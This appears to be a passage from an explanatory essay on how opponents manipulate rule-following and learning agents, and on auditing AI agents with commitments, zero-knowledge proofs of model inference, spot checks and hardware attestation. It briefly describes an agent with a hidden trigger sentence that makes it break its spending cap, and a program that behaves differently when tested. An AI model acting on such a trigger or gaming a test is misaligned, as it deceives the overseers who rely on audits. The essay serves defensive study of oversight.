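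In 2024 a passenger in San Francisco posted a video of two men who stood in front of her Waymo robotaxi and asked for her phone number while it waited. The video shows that people can exploit the rule that the car stops for anyone in its path, but not how often they do.

In an early field experiment, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues (*Ghost Driver*, 2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people who met the apparently empty car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. People dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This is only weak evidence against Millard-Ball's prediction, because these people had no experience of driverless cars and no reason to believe that this one would always stop, whereas people who meet robotaxis every day have had time to learn how they behave.

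Stopping distance also limits how far pedestrians can exploit the car. At 13 meters per second (about 29 miles per hour), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 14 meters to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Whatever its rules, it can't stop in time for somebody who steps out five meters ahead, so a sensible pedestrian still has to leave it some room.

Unlike an index fund, the car can't follow its rule and hide its action, because the pedestrian chooses when it must yield. If it yielded only at random, pedestrians would lose the guarantee that it will stop. A city can instead reduce what pedestrians gain from exploiting the rule, for example by adding crosswalks with short waits, so that people have less reason to step out elsewhere.

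### Pilots who must climb or descend

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates whether any of them will come too close. If so, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

Pilots normally have to obey TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if an air traffic controller tells them something else. A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, showed why. One crew descended as its TCAS instructed, while the other descended because a controller told it to. The rule works only if each crew can count on the other to follow it, so making the response unpredictable would defeat its purpose.

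TCAS is vulnerable because it responds to signals rather than to the aircraft themselves. Signals that seem to come from an aircraft on a collision course can trigger an alert when nothing is there, and the crew then reacts to it under the same rule that protects passengers from real intruders.

On March 1, 2025, several crews approaching Washington National Airport received alerts about nearby aircraft that did not exist. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the alerts by testing anti-drone equipment. According to Cruz, the equipment used the same radio band as the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and the Federal Aviation Administration had warned both agencies of the interference risk.

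According to that account, nobody was trying to exploit the rule and nobody gained from the alerts. But a deliberate deception could look the same from the cockpit, and the crew has no time to investigate. False alerts also do long-term harm if they make pilots slower to obey real ones. The best protection is to keep the response mandatory and improve the evidence that triggers it, for example by checking whether another source confirms the intruder.

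### A buyer whose limit the seller knows

People can exploit a known rule when it forces an action that they can foresee or trigger, and that they gain from. Vanguard's funds loosened their rule by accepting some tracking error. The airliner can't do that, but better evidence would make its response harder to trigger. Sometimes it is easiest to change what the other person gains, as in a simple negotiation.

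Suppose the purchasing agent needs a printer and will accept any quote up to its limit. The printer costs the only seller $600 to supply, and the seller thinks the agent's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $600 and $1,000. The seller's best quote is $800, which the agent accepts half the time, for an average profit of $100. If the seller learns the limit before quoting, it can ask for that amount and always make the sale. Its average profit doubles to $200, and the company always pays the agent's full limit.

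The company could keep the limit secret, or let the agent reject some quotes that it can afford. But knowing the limit helps a seller much less if a second seller can supply the same printer for $650. Even if both sellers know that the agent can spend $1,000 and will buy from whoever is cheaper, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches about $650, when the second seller drops out.

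## Which guarantees protect a learning agent from manipulation?

The index funds and robotaxis followed fixed rules. An agent can instead learn from experience and stop making choices that turn out badly. But an opponent who knows how the agent learns may be able to profit by giving it misleading experience. Whether the opponent succeeds depends on what the agent's designers can guarantee about its learning.

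### Why avoiding regret takes randomness

Suppose a customs agency has two border crossings, north and south, and its agent can search only one of them each day. A smuggler sends one truck a day through one of the crossings, and the agent scores a point each time it searches the right one. By the end of the year it has caught 150 trucks, but 200 of the 365 went north, so it would have caught 50 more by searching there every day. Those 50 trucks are its regret, which is how much more an agent would have scored by always taking the single action that turned out best.

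An agent has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that a deterministic agent can't achieve this. Suppose the agent searches one of two crossings each day, and a smuggler who can predict its choice sends a truck through the other. The agent never catches anything. The smuggler must have used one of the crossings on at least half of the days, and always searching there would have caught those trucks. The agent's average regret is therefore at least half a truck a day, however long the game lasts. The same argument works with more than two actions if the opponent can give the agent's choice a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1.

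An overseer therefore can't have both this guarantee and a reliable forecast of the agent's next action, because a smuggler with the same forecast could break the guarantee.

The agent can still publish its odds. A common algorithm called exponential weights gives each action a weight that grows whenever the action would have paid off, and then picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. In a fast-learning version, each success doubles the weight. If the smuggler has gone north three times and south twice, the weights are 8 and 4, so the agent searches north with probability 2/3. With a slower, well-chosen learning rate, the average regret per round is at most

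2 × √(ln k ÷ n)

for *k* actions, *n* rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. For the two crossings, the bound is 0.087 trucks a day over one year and 0.028 over ten. It holds even if the smuggler knows the algorithm and the full history, and can therefore calculate today's odds exactly, as long as today's draw stays secret.

The proof assumes that somebody chooses the payoffs to hurt the agent. Hartline notes that if the payoffs instead come from the same probability distribution every day, an agent can do as well as possible without randomizing, by always picking the action with the best record so far.

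### How an agent with no regret can still lose out

We need to know what someone could have earned without manipulation to tell whether they have manipulated an agent. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by openly committing to one fixed strategy when the other player responds as well as possible. In the printer negotiation, this benchmark was the $100 average profit of the seller who did not know the agent's limit.

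*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn roughly this much per round from any no-regret agent. The opponent repeats the fixed strategy and waits for the agent to learn the best response. The danger is that the opponent might earn more by changing strategy along the way.

Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which this happens. In the version below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the agent's.

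| Opponent plays | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Mid | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right, which would give the opponent 2. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 every round. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most zero whatever the agent plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

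Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the agent always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Opponent's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

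The opponent earns 900, or 0.9 a round, instead of the Stackelberg value of 0. The agent earns 0. In hindsight, playing Left every round would have earned it −450, and playing Mid or Right every round would have earned it 0. Its regret is therefore zero, even though the opponent steered it throughout.

The trick relies on the agent's long memory. During the first half, Top gives Mid a hypothetical loss of 500. Mid is the best choice in every round of the second half, but it gains only 1 a round, so its total catches up with Right's only when the game ends.

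This simple agent is deterministic, so it has no guarantee against other opponents. But Deng and colleagues proved that the trick also works against a large class of algorithms that do have one, including exponential weights. These algorithms, which they call mean-based, almost never choose an action whose past total is well behind the best. A mean-based agent draws its actions at random, but anyone who knows the totals can predict its next action accurately unless the leading actions have similar totals.

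Sellers can use such algorithms against buyers. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018, according to Hartline, that a seller can extract the full surplus from a buyer who learns to bid with a mean-based algorithm. In the printer example, suppose the agent's limit changed at random from one purchase to the next. A seller who could design the auction could then raise its average profit from $100 to nearly $200, about what it would earn if it knew the limit every time.

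A learning agent can still be manipulated even if it has low regret over every stretch of the game, rather than just over the whole game. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, describe an algorithm that meets this requirement. In a game with three actions on each side, an opponent can average 1/2 per round against it, above the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

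*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that planning the best sequence of moves against a given learning algorithm can be computationally hard, although the Stackelberg value is easy to calculate. This hardness offers limited protection, since an opponent can profit without the best plan, for example by playing Top and then Bottom, which takes no planning.

In some games, having no regret is enough to protect the agent. Deng and colleagues proved that the opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the agent has only two actions. The game between the smuggler and the customs agent meets both conditions, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers will often be in a game that meets neither.

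### Comparing each action with its replacement

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more an agent could have earned by replacing each action with a fixed alternative every time it played that action. In the 1,000-round game, the agent played Right in 450 rounds, and the opponent played Bottom in each of those 450. Replacing Right with Mid would have earned the agent 450 more. Replacing Left would not have helped. The agent's swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round, although its ordinary regret is zero.

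Blum and Mansour showed how to build an agent with vanishing swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary learning algorithm for each of the agent's actions. The copy for Right learns mainly from rounds in which the agent is likely to play Right, so the losses Mid would have made during the first half barely affect it. When the opponent switches to Bottom and the agent moves to Right, this copy soon learns that Mid would have a higher payoff.

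Deng and colleagues proved that an agent with vanishing swap regret holds the opponent to the Stackelberg value, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero. The argument goes as follows:

1. Sort the rounds into groups by the action the agent played.
2. Within each group, treat the share of rounds in which the opponent used each action as a mixed strategy.
3. If the agent has no swap regret, its action in that group is a best response to that mixed strategy. Otherwise, replacing the action would have earned it more.
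4. By definition, the opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value from a strategy to which the agent responds as well as possible. This limits the opponent's average in every group, and so in the whole game.

The 1,000-round game fails at the third step because Right was not a best response to the 450 rounds of Bottom in its group. The opponent made all its profit in that group. It earned nothing in the other group, where Left was a best response to 500 rounds of Top and 50 of Bottom.

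The converse is also true. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if some sequence of payoffs gives an agent a total swap regret of *R*, there is a game in which an opponent can earn *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value. This game pays the opponent half of what the agent would have gained from the best replacement rule.

In the example, that rule is "play Mid instead of Right". The opponent earns 0.5 when it plays Bottom against Right, loses 0.5 when it plays Top against Right, and otherwise gets nothing. The Stackelberg value is still 0, because an agent that responds as well as possible never plays Right when Mid would earn it more. But if the opponent uses the same sequence of 500 Tops and 500 Bottoms again, it earns 0.5 in each of 450 rounds, or 225 in total.

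An overseer who wants to publish a guarantee about a learning agent has to choose the property carefully. An opponent who knows only that the agent has no regret still has a reason to look for ways to steer it. But if the agent has no swap regret, then over a long game the opponent can't gain much more by steering it than by playing its own best fixed strategy.

Preventing manipulation isn't always in the agent's interest. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both sides do better if the agent uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate. But using such an algorithm would be risky for a company that doesn't know what its opponents want.

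### Slow protection and harder games

The limit on the opponent's earnings applies fully only once swap regret is close to zero, and Hartline warns that this can take a long time. Suppose a seller earns $1 whenever the agent buys premium paper, but the agent would save one cent by buying standard paper. If the agent always made the better choice, the seller would earn nothing. But an agent that always buys premium paper has a swap regret of only one cent a purchase, and the seller earns the full dollar. If the agent's swap regret falls to a tenth of a cent, the seller can still average ten cents a purchase.

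For two actions and payoffs of up to $1, a standard bound guarantees a swap regret as low as a tenth of a cent only after about 5.5 million purchases. An algorithm tuned for stakes of only a cent could learn much faster. In general, an agent has little incentive to correct a mistake that costs it almost nothing, even if the mistake is worth a lot to somebody else.

The guarantee also depends on both players having fixed payoffs and no private information. In a Bayesian game, the agent has information that the opponent lacks, such as a spending limit that changes with every purchase. Mansour and colleagues found games in which an opponent can manipulate an agent even if it runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible limit. Similar problems arise in extensive-form games, such as poker or bargaining, in which players take several actions in sequence.

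Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a stricter measure, profile swap regret, that works for both kinds of game. An agent is safe from manipulation exactly when its average profile swap regret approaches zero, and they designed efficient algorithms that achieve this. But calculating the measure from a record of play is NP-hard, so it can be easier to build an agent with this property than to confirm from its record that it behaved accordingly.

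A spending cap creates another difficulty. Suppose the purchasing agent can afford 500 of the next 1,000 special offers. The first 500 save the company $1 each, and the last 500 will either all save nothing or all save $2 each. If the later offers save nothing, the rule "buy every offer until the money runs out" would have saved $500. If they save $2 each, "buy every second offer" would have saved $750. An agent that buys *x* of the early offers falls at least 500 − *x* dollars short of the first rule in the first case and at least *x* − 250 dollars short of the second rule in the second case. These two amounts add up to $250, so the agent falls at least $125 short in one of the cases. The average shortfall per offer doesn't shrink in longer versions of the game.

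No agent with a budget can therefore guarantee low regret against every opponent. But Fikioris and colleagues showed that it can protect itself from manipulation. Their agent makes a randomized forecast of the payoffs and costs it will face and chooses the best response it can afford on average. If its spending gets too far ahead of schedule, it takes an action that costs nothing, so it never exceeds its budget. Over *T* rounds, an opponent can earn at most *T* times a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value, plus an amount that grows in proportion to √*T*. The agent also has low regret if the opponent sticks to one mixed strategy or changes it only a few times.

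As in matching pennies, this protection generally needs randomness, but some markets don't require it. In earlier work, the same researchers studied repeated second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. They analyzed a deterministic rule that raises an agent's bids after it underspends and lowers them after it overspends. Under a mild assumption about how much the agent values the items, the rule is safe from manipulation even though anyone can predict its bids.

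### Two protected agents and one opponent

An opponent may be able to manipulate two agents together even if each has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an opponent and two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each agent earns 1 if it matches the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 if the agents choose different numbers.

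Both agents use Blum and Mansour's method. They see the same history, so in any given round they have the same probability *p* of choosing 1, but they draw independently. They disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and 42% when *p* is 0.7. The opponent therefore wants to keep *p* close to 0.5.

If the opponent chooses 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss each round, one number will usually get ahead by chance. Both agents then start to favor it, so they disagree less often. If the opponent instead alternates between 0 and 1, neither number ever gets ahead by more than one, and the agents keep disagreeing about half the time. Collina and colleagues proved that alternating beats every fixed strategy by an amount per round that does not shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

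The proven lower limit is only about 0.00001 a round, but a rough calculation for the fair coin suggests that alternating raises the rate of disagreement by one to two percentage points.

The manipulation doesn't lower the agents' own scores, since each still matches the opponent about half the time. But it harms anyone who needs the agents to agree, such as a bank that freezes a payment only if two fraud checkers flag the same account. Swap regret doesn't reflect this harm because it measures only what each agent could have gained by changing its own actions.

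Sharing secret random numbers, as the two delivery robots do, would solve the problem, because the agents could then act as a single player and the theory for one agent would apply again. But Collina and colleagues consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner wants to profit from the sellers' pricing algorithms. These sellers may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

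For such cases, they designed algorithms that protect the group without shared secrets. Every round, each agent calculates the same Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium is for an imaginary game in which the agents have their real payoffs, but the opponent earns more by pushing the record of play further from a set of safe outcomes. In the basic safe outcomes, the opponent uses one fixed strategy and the agents respond with an equilibrium among themselves. Each agent then plays its part of the calculated equilibrium, drawing its action independently of the others.

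If all the agents follow the full version of this method, the opponent can gain only a vanishing amount per round by varying its strategy. The agents must know one another's payoffs and see the opponent's actions, but they don't need to know what the opponent wants. Each agent also checks whether its results fit what it would expect if the others were following the method, and switches to an algorithm that needs no cooperation if they don't fit. It therefore keeps its guarantee of vanishing swap regret even if the others defect, but the group loses its protection.

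The protection may also take a long time to develop. The bound on each agent's average swap regret in the full version shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only halves it.

Calculating equilibria is also slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues proved that no method for protecting agents in every game can avoid this work. Their proof starts with any game between two agents and adds an opponent who sees the current probabilities of the agents' actions before moving. Each round, the opponent can either pass and earn nothing, or name an agent and an alternative action and earn whatever that agent would gain on average by switching to it.

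If the agents are at an equilibrium, neither can gain by switching, so the opponent earns nothing. Agents that keep the opponent's average earnings close to zero must spend most rounds close to an equilibrium. Anyone can then find an approximate equilibrium of the original game by running the agents, picking a round at random and reading off their probabilities. A fast way to protect agents in every game would therefore give a fast way to find approximate equilibria in every two-player game, which computer scientists think is impossible.

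The result does not rule out fast methods for particular kinds of games, and researchers have already found some for single-item auctions. If one company runs both agents, it is simpler to let them share secret random numbers.

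## How can a guarantee be checked without revealing actions in advance?

Suppose a trucking firm suspects that customs officials choose search days to spare a competitor. The customs agency replies that its AI agent searches on exactly five days out of every ten and picks them at random. The agency can't settle the matter by publishing next week's schedule, because smugglers would read it too.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with tax audits and airport screening. If the rule for selecting people is public, tax cheats and terrorists can plan around it. Publishing the rule may not satisfy honest people either, since a searched traveler can still wonder whether the officers followed it.

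An auditor could check a proof about the agent's program, test the program on sample cases, or examine cryptographic records of what the agent did.

### A proof about the program

A proof can show that the program always schedules five searches in every ten-day period, including future ones, without revealing the days. If a runtime monitor enforces the rule, only the monitor needs a proof.

The auditor has to trust that the formal rule matches the agency's promise, and that the agency runs the verified program. Kroll and colleagues give an example where the second assumption failed. Many US jurisdictions require officials to certify voting software before an election, but polling places have often used newer, uncertified versions because officials wanted bug fixes or extra features.

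### Testing and the rule of three

An auditor who can't see the code can run the agent many times and look for violations. Suppose the purchasing agent breaches its spending cap in a fraction *p* of runs, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no breach in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest breach rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, the auditor solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

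Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 0.1%. One breach in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The bound means that an agent with a breach rate above 0.1% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It still allows substantial risk, because even a 0.1% chance of a breach each day adds up over a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs.

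The rule also assumes that future runs will resemble the tests. Suppose the agent ignores its cap whenever an invoice contains a certain sentence, which appears in one in ten million ordinary invoices. A test on 3,000 ordinary invoices will almost certainly miss this. But a fraudster who discovers the sentence can put it in every invoice they submit, and the agent will breach its cap on all of them.

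The agent can change too. If the company installs a new version, the 3,000 clean runs tested only the old one. Kroll and colleagues note that some machine-learning systems update their rules after every decision, so each decision produces a new version. A program may also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did to pass emissions tests.

### Why one run can't show that an agent is unpredictable

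An auditor can see from a single ten-day record whether the agent made five searches, but not whether it chose the days at random. A fair draw produces every possible schedule with probability 1/252, including the suspicious-looking one with searches on the first five days and none afterwards. An agent with a fixed timetable could also produce a record that looks random.

Unpredictability depends on the probabilities of all the schedules the agent might have chosen. Fremont and colleagues make a similar point about their soft constraint, which limits the distribution a program draws from rather than any individual sequence.

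In 2008 the computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on a whole set of traces. One example is the ban on treating apartment applicants differently because of their sex. Showing that an agent has broken this ban requires comparing traces.

Another hyperproperty is that both choices remain possible every morning. No number of runs can disprove it, because a choice the auditor has never seen might appear in the next run. Checking a cap on the probability of any one schedule requires more information than the set of possible traces, because two of the inspection rules compared earlier allowed the same 252 schedules but gave them different probabilities.

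Repeated runs provide some evidence. An agent that secretly rotates among three schedules must repeat one within any four periods. If all 252 schedules are equally likely each period, a schedule repeats within four periods only 2.4% of the time.

Someone may still be able to predict the agent even if its schedules don't repeat. Computers usually calculate random-looking numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the others. Schedules made from these numbers can pass every practical statistical test, yet an official who knows the seed can work out the schedules in advance and sell them to smugglers. The auditor therefore has to find out where the seed came from and who knew it.

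### Sealing the program and the seed

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. From a file and a secret opening key, the agency calculates a short string of characters and publishes it. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the agency can't later produce a different file that fits. The agency could use a commitment as follows:

1. Before the ten days begin, it fixes the program and a secret seed and publishes a commitment to both, for example in a newspaper.
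2. Each morning, the program calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and the date. It orders a search if this number is below the number of searches left divided by the number of days left.
3. The agency records each day's action.
4. After the ten days, it gives the auditor the program, the seed and the opening key. The auditor checks them against the commitment, recalculates every draw and compares the results with the record.

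The first four days might look like this:

| Day | Searches left | Days left | Chance of a search | Number from the seed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.31 | search |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.62 | no search |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | search |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.90 | no search |

If the officers recorded no search on day 3, the auditor will notice the mismatch. If they let the trucks through but recorded a search, the auditor can't detect this from the calculation and needs other evidence, such as the trucking firms' own logs.

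The agency reveals the seed only after the days that the seed determined have passed. It can keep using the program, because a good mixed strategy works even when the opponent knows the odds, but it needs a new seed. The seed also has to be long. If the agency used the same six-digit seed for several periods, a smuggler with a copy of the program could test all million possible seeds against the past searches, and after three periods probably only the right one would fit.

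The agency might refuse to open its commitment or have sealed a meaningless file. Kroll and colleagues point out that the auditor would then know the agency had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest an oversight authority could assume the worst, as courts can when someone destroys evidence.

### Who chooses the seed

A commitment doesn't stop the agency from choosing a convenient seed before sealing it. Suppose an official wants no searches on two particular days, when a friend will be crossing. About 22% of the 252 schedules leave both days free, so the official would have to try only four or five seeds on average, and nobody could tell from the published string that the seed had been chosen this way.

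To prevent this, an outsider has to contribute a second random number after the agency has committed to its own. The program then calculates the seed from both. The agency can no longer adjust its number, and the outsider can't steer the result without knowing the agency's number. Even the trucking firms could contribute, though one of them might be smuggling, because according to Kroll and colleagues the result is unpredictable as long as at least one participant supplied a random number.

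For the greatest confidence, they recommend mixing numbers from the decision-maker and a trusted third party with an identifier that nobody can easily change, such as a social security number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every few minutes for such purposes. Some people distrust these numbers because the National Security Agency probably put a secret weakness into one of the institute's earlier standards.

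Outside numbers don't protect the seed from insiders who can read it afterwards. An employee of a US lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the winning numbers, and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The customs agency could reduce this risk by adding a new public random number every morning, so that its own staff couldn't work out the next day's decision in advance.

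Officials can also cheat by changing the order of decisions. If the agent makes a separate draw for each truck, an official who knows the next draw will be "no search" can move a friend's truck to the front of the line. Kroll and colleagues call this "shopping" for random values. The agency can prevent it by fixing the order in advance, or by calculating each draw from the seed and the truck's registration number.

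### Proving compliance while the record stays sealed

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The customs agency could use one before its first search. It would seal ten numbers, one for each day, with 1 for a search and 0 for no search. Some kinds of commitment let anybody combine the ten sealed numbers into a sealed total, which the agency can open without opening the individual numbers. If the total is 5, the schedule seems to contain five searches.

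The agency could still have sealed a 5 for Monday and a 0 for every other day. To rule this out, it adds a short zero-knowledge proof that each number is either 0 or 1. The public can now be sure that the schedule contains exactly five searches, but learns nothing more about which days they are. Each evening, the agency opens that day's number.

Longer calculations need a more general method. The prover writes the program's run as a list of equations and commits to all the values in them. The checker multiplies the error in each equation by a random number and tests whether the results add up to zero. They always do if every equation holds, but if any equation fails, they do so with probability 1/*q*, where *q* is the number of possible values for each random number, often more than 2¹⁰⁰. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that its answers reveal nothing about the committed values.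 A company could use such a proof to show its bank that its purchasing agent paid only approved suppliers and never exceeded $1,000 a day, without naming the suppliers.

Kroll and colleagues proposed using these tools in the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Some applicants suspected the government of favoritism, and in the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Nobody could rerun a draw, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Publishing the applications would have exposed the applicants, and winners already risked reprisals from people who suspected them of having secretly worked for the United States.

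Under the proposal, the department would publish commitments to its software and the applications, and outside organizations or the applicants would contribute to the seed. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, had produced the announced winners.

Kroll and colleagues argued against the dominant view among legal scholars, who had been calling for more transparency for 20 years. A supporter of that view could reply that the proof shows only that an agency applied its secret rule consistently, so the public still can't judge the rule. Kroll and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't make a policy good. They answer that a court or oversight body can open the commitments later, but this helps only if that body has the time and the will to look. They also acknowledge that, under the visa proposal, the department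 could add invented applicants and give their visas to anyone it liked. Preventing this requires further techniques from secure voting.

### What proofs can verify about a language model

If a language model makes the decisions, an auditor may want proof of which model produced them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

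Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported a time of 150 seconds per token (a fragment of text) for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a newer system and compares it with FlashProve.

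| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the model's parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

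A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast commercial setup takes to process the same text. A company could easily afford a proof when its agent makes a $400 payment, but perhaps not for every message the agent reads.

Both systems require the provider to run a modified model. Language models normally use rounded arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the result. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 as 101. A tiny difference can change one token and therefore everything after it. This also makes it harder for an auditor to reproduce a sealed run.

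Sable avoids the problem by using only whole numbers, with exact rules for rounding. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Sable also proves that the model sampled its tokens correctly from a given seed, which FlashProve does not check. The customer contributes to the seed, so the provider can't rig it. But the checker knows the seed, which would be dangerous for a customs agent that must stay unpredictable. Sable's proofs also leak enough information that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's parameters. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable for models whose parameters are already public.

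*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a test with 512 tokens, proving the parts of the calculation it covers took 16 to 131 seconds, depending on the model.

None of these proofs shows that a model's output obeys a rule. But a company can prove that its agent kept to a spending cap without proving anything about the model. The proof has to cover only the monitor's work, which is one addition and one comparison per payment, whereas a model with 32 billion parameters does roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations per token.

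### Spot checks on a sealed record

Commitments can also make sampling safe against a dishonest operator. Suppose the company seals the records of a million payments. The auditor then picks 3,000 of them (0.3%) at random for the company to open, and sees only those. If all 3,000 are in order, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the share of bad payments in the record. This holds even if the company chose which payments to falsify, because it sealed the records before it knew which ones the auditor would pick.

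Song applies the same idea to language models. The provider runs its model with ordinary rounded arithmetic, seals a record of the calculation and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the calculation is bad, a check of *k* random pieces will miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ.

A cheating provider could keep making new records until the sample missed the bad parts. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With σ at 50%, sampling 105 pieces from each of three groups is enough, because the chance that any attempt gets past the check on one group is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering σ to 10% requires 691 pieces per group.

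At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half the calculation and still pass. But the system should catch a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, because nearly every piece of the calculation would then be wrong. Spot checks are much less useful for a rule that an agent must never break. If one payment in a million breaches the cap, a sample of 3,000 payments will almost certainly include no breach.

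### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation can also show an auditor which program is running without revealing its inputs or actions. The computer chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement identifying the loaded software. This avoids the need for a proof that takes 40 times as much computation as running the model.

In return, as Song points out, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. They also have to trust that the chip resists side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The method works only on chips that support it.

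The customs agency could use attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the program being run, to show that it is running the certified program. The uncertified voting machines could not have done this. But anyone who extracted the chip's key could sign the same statement while running a different program.
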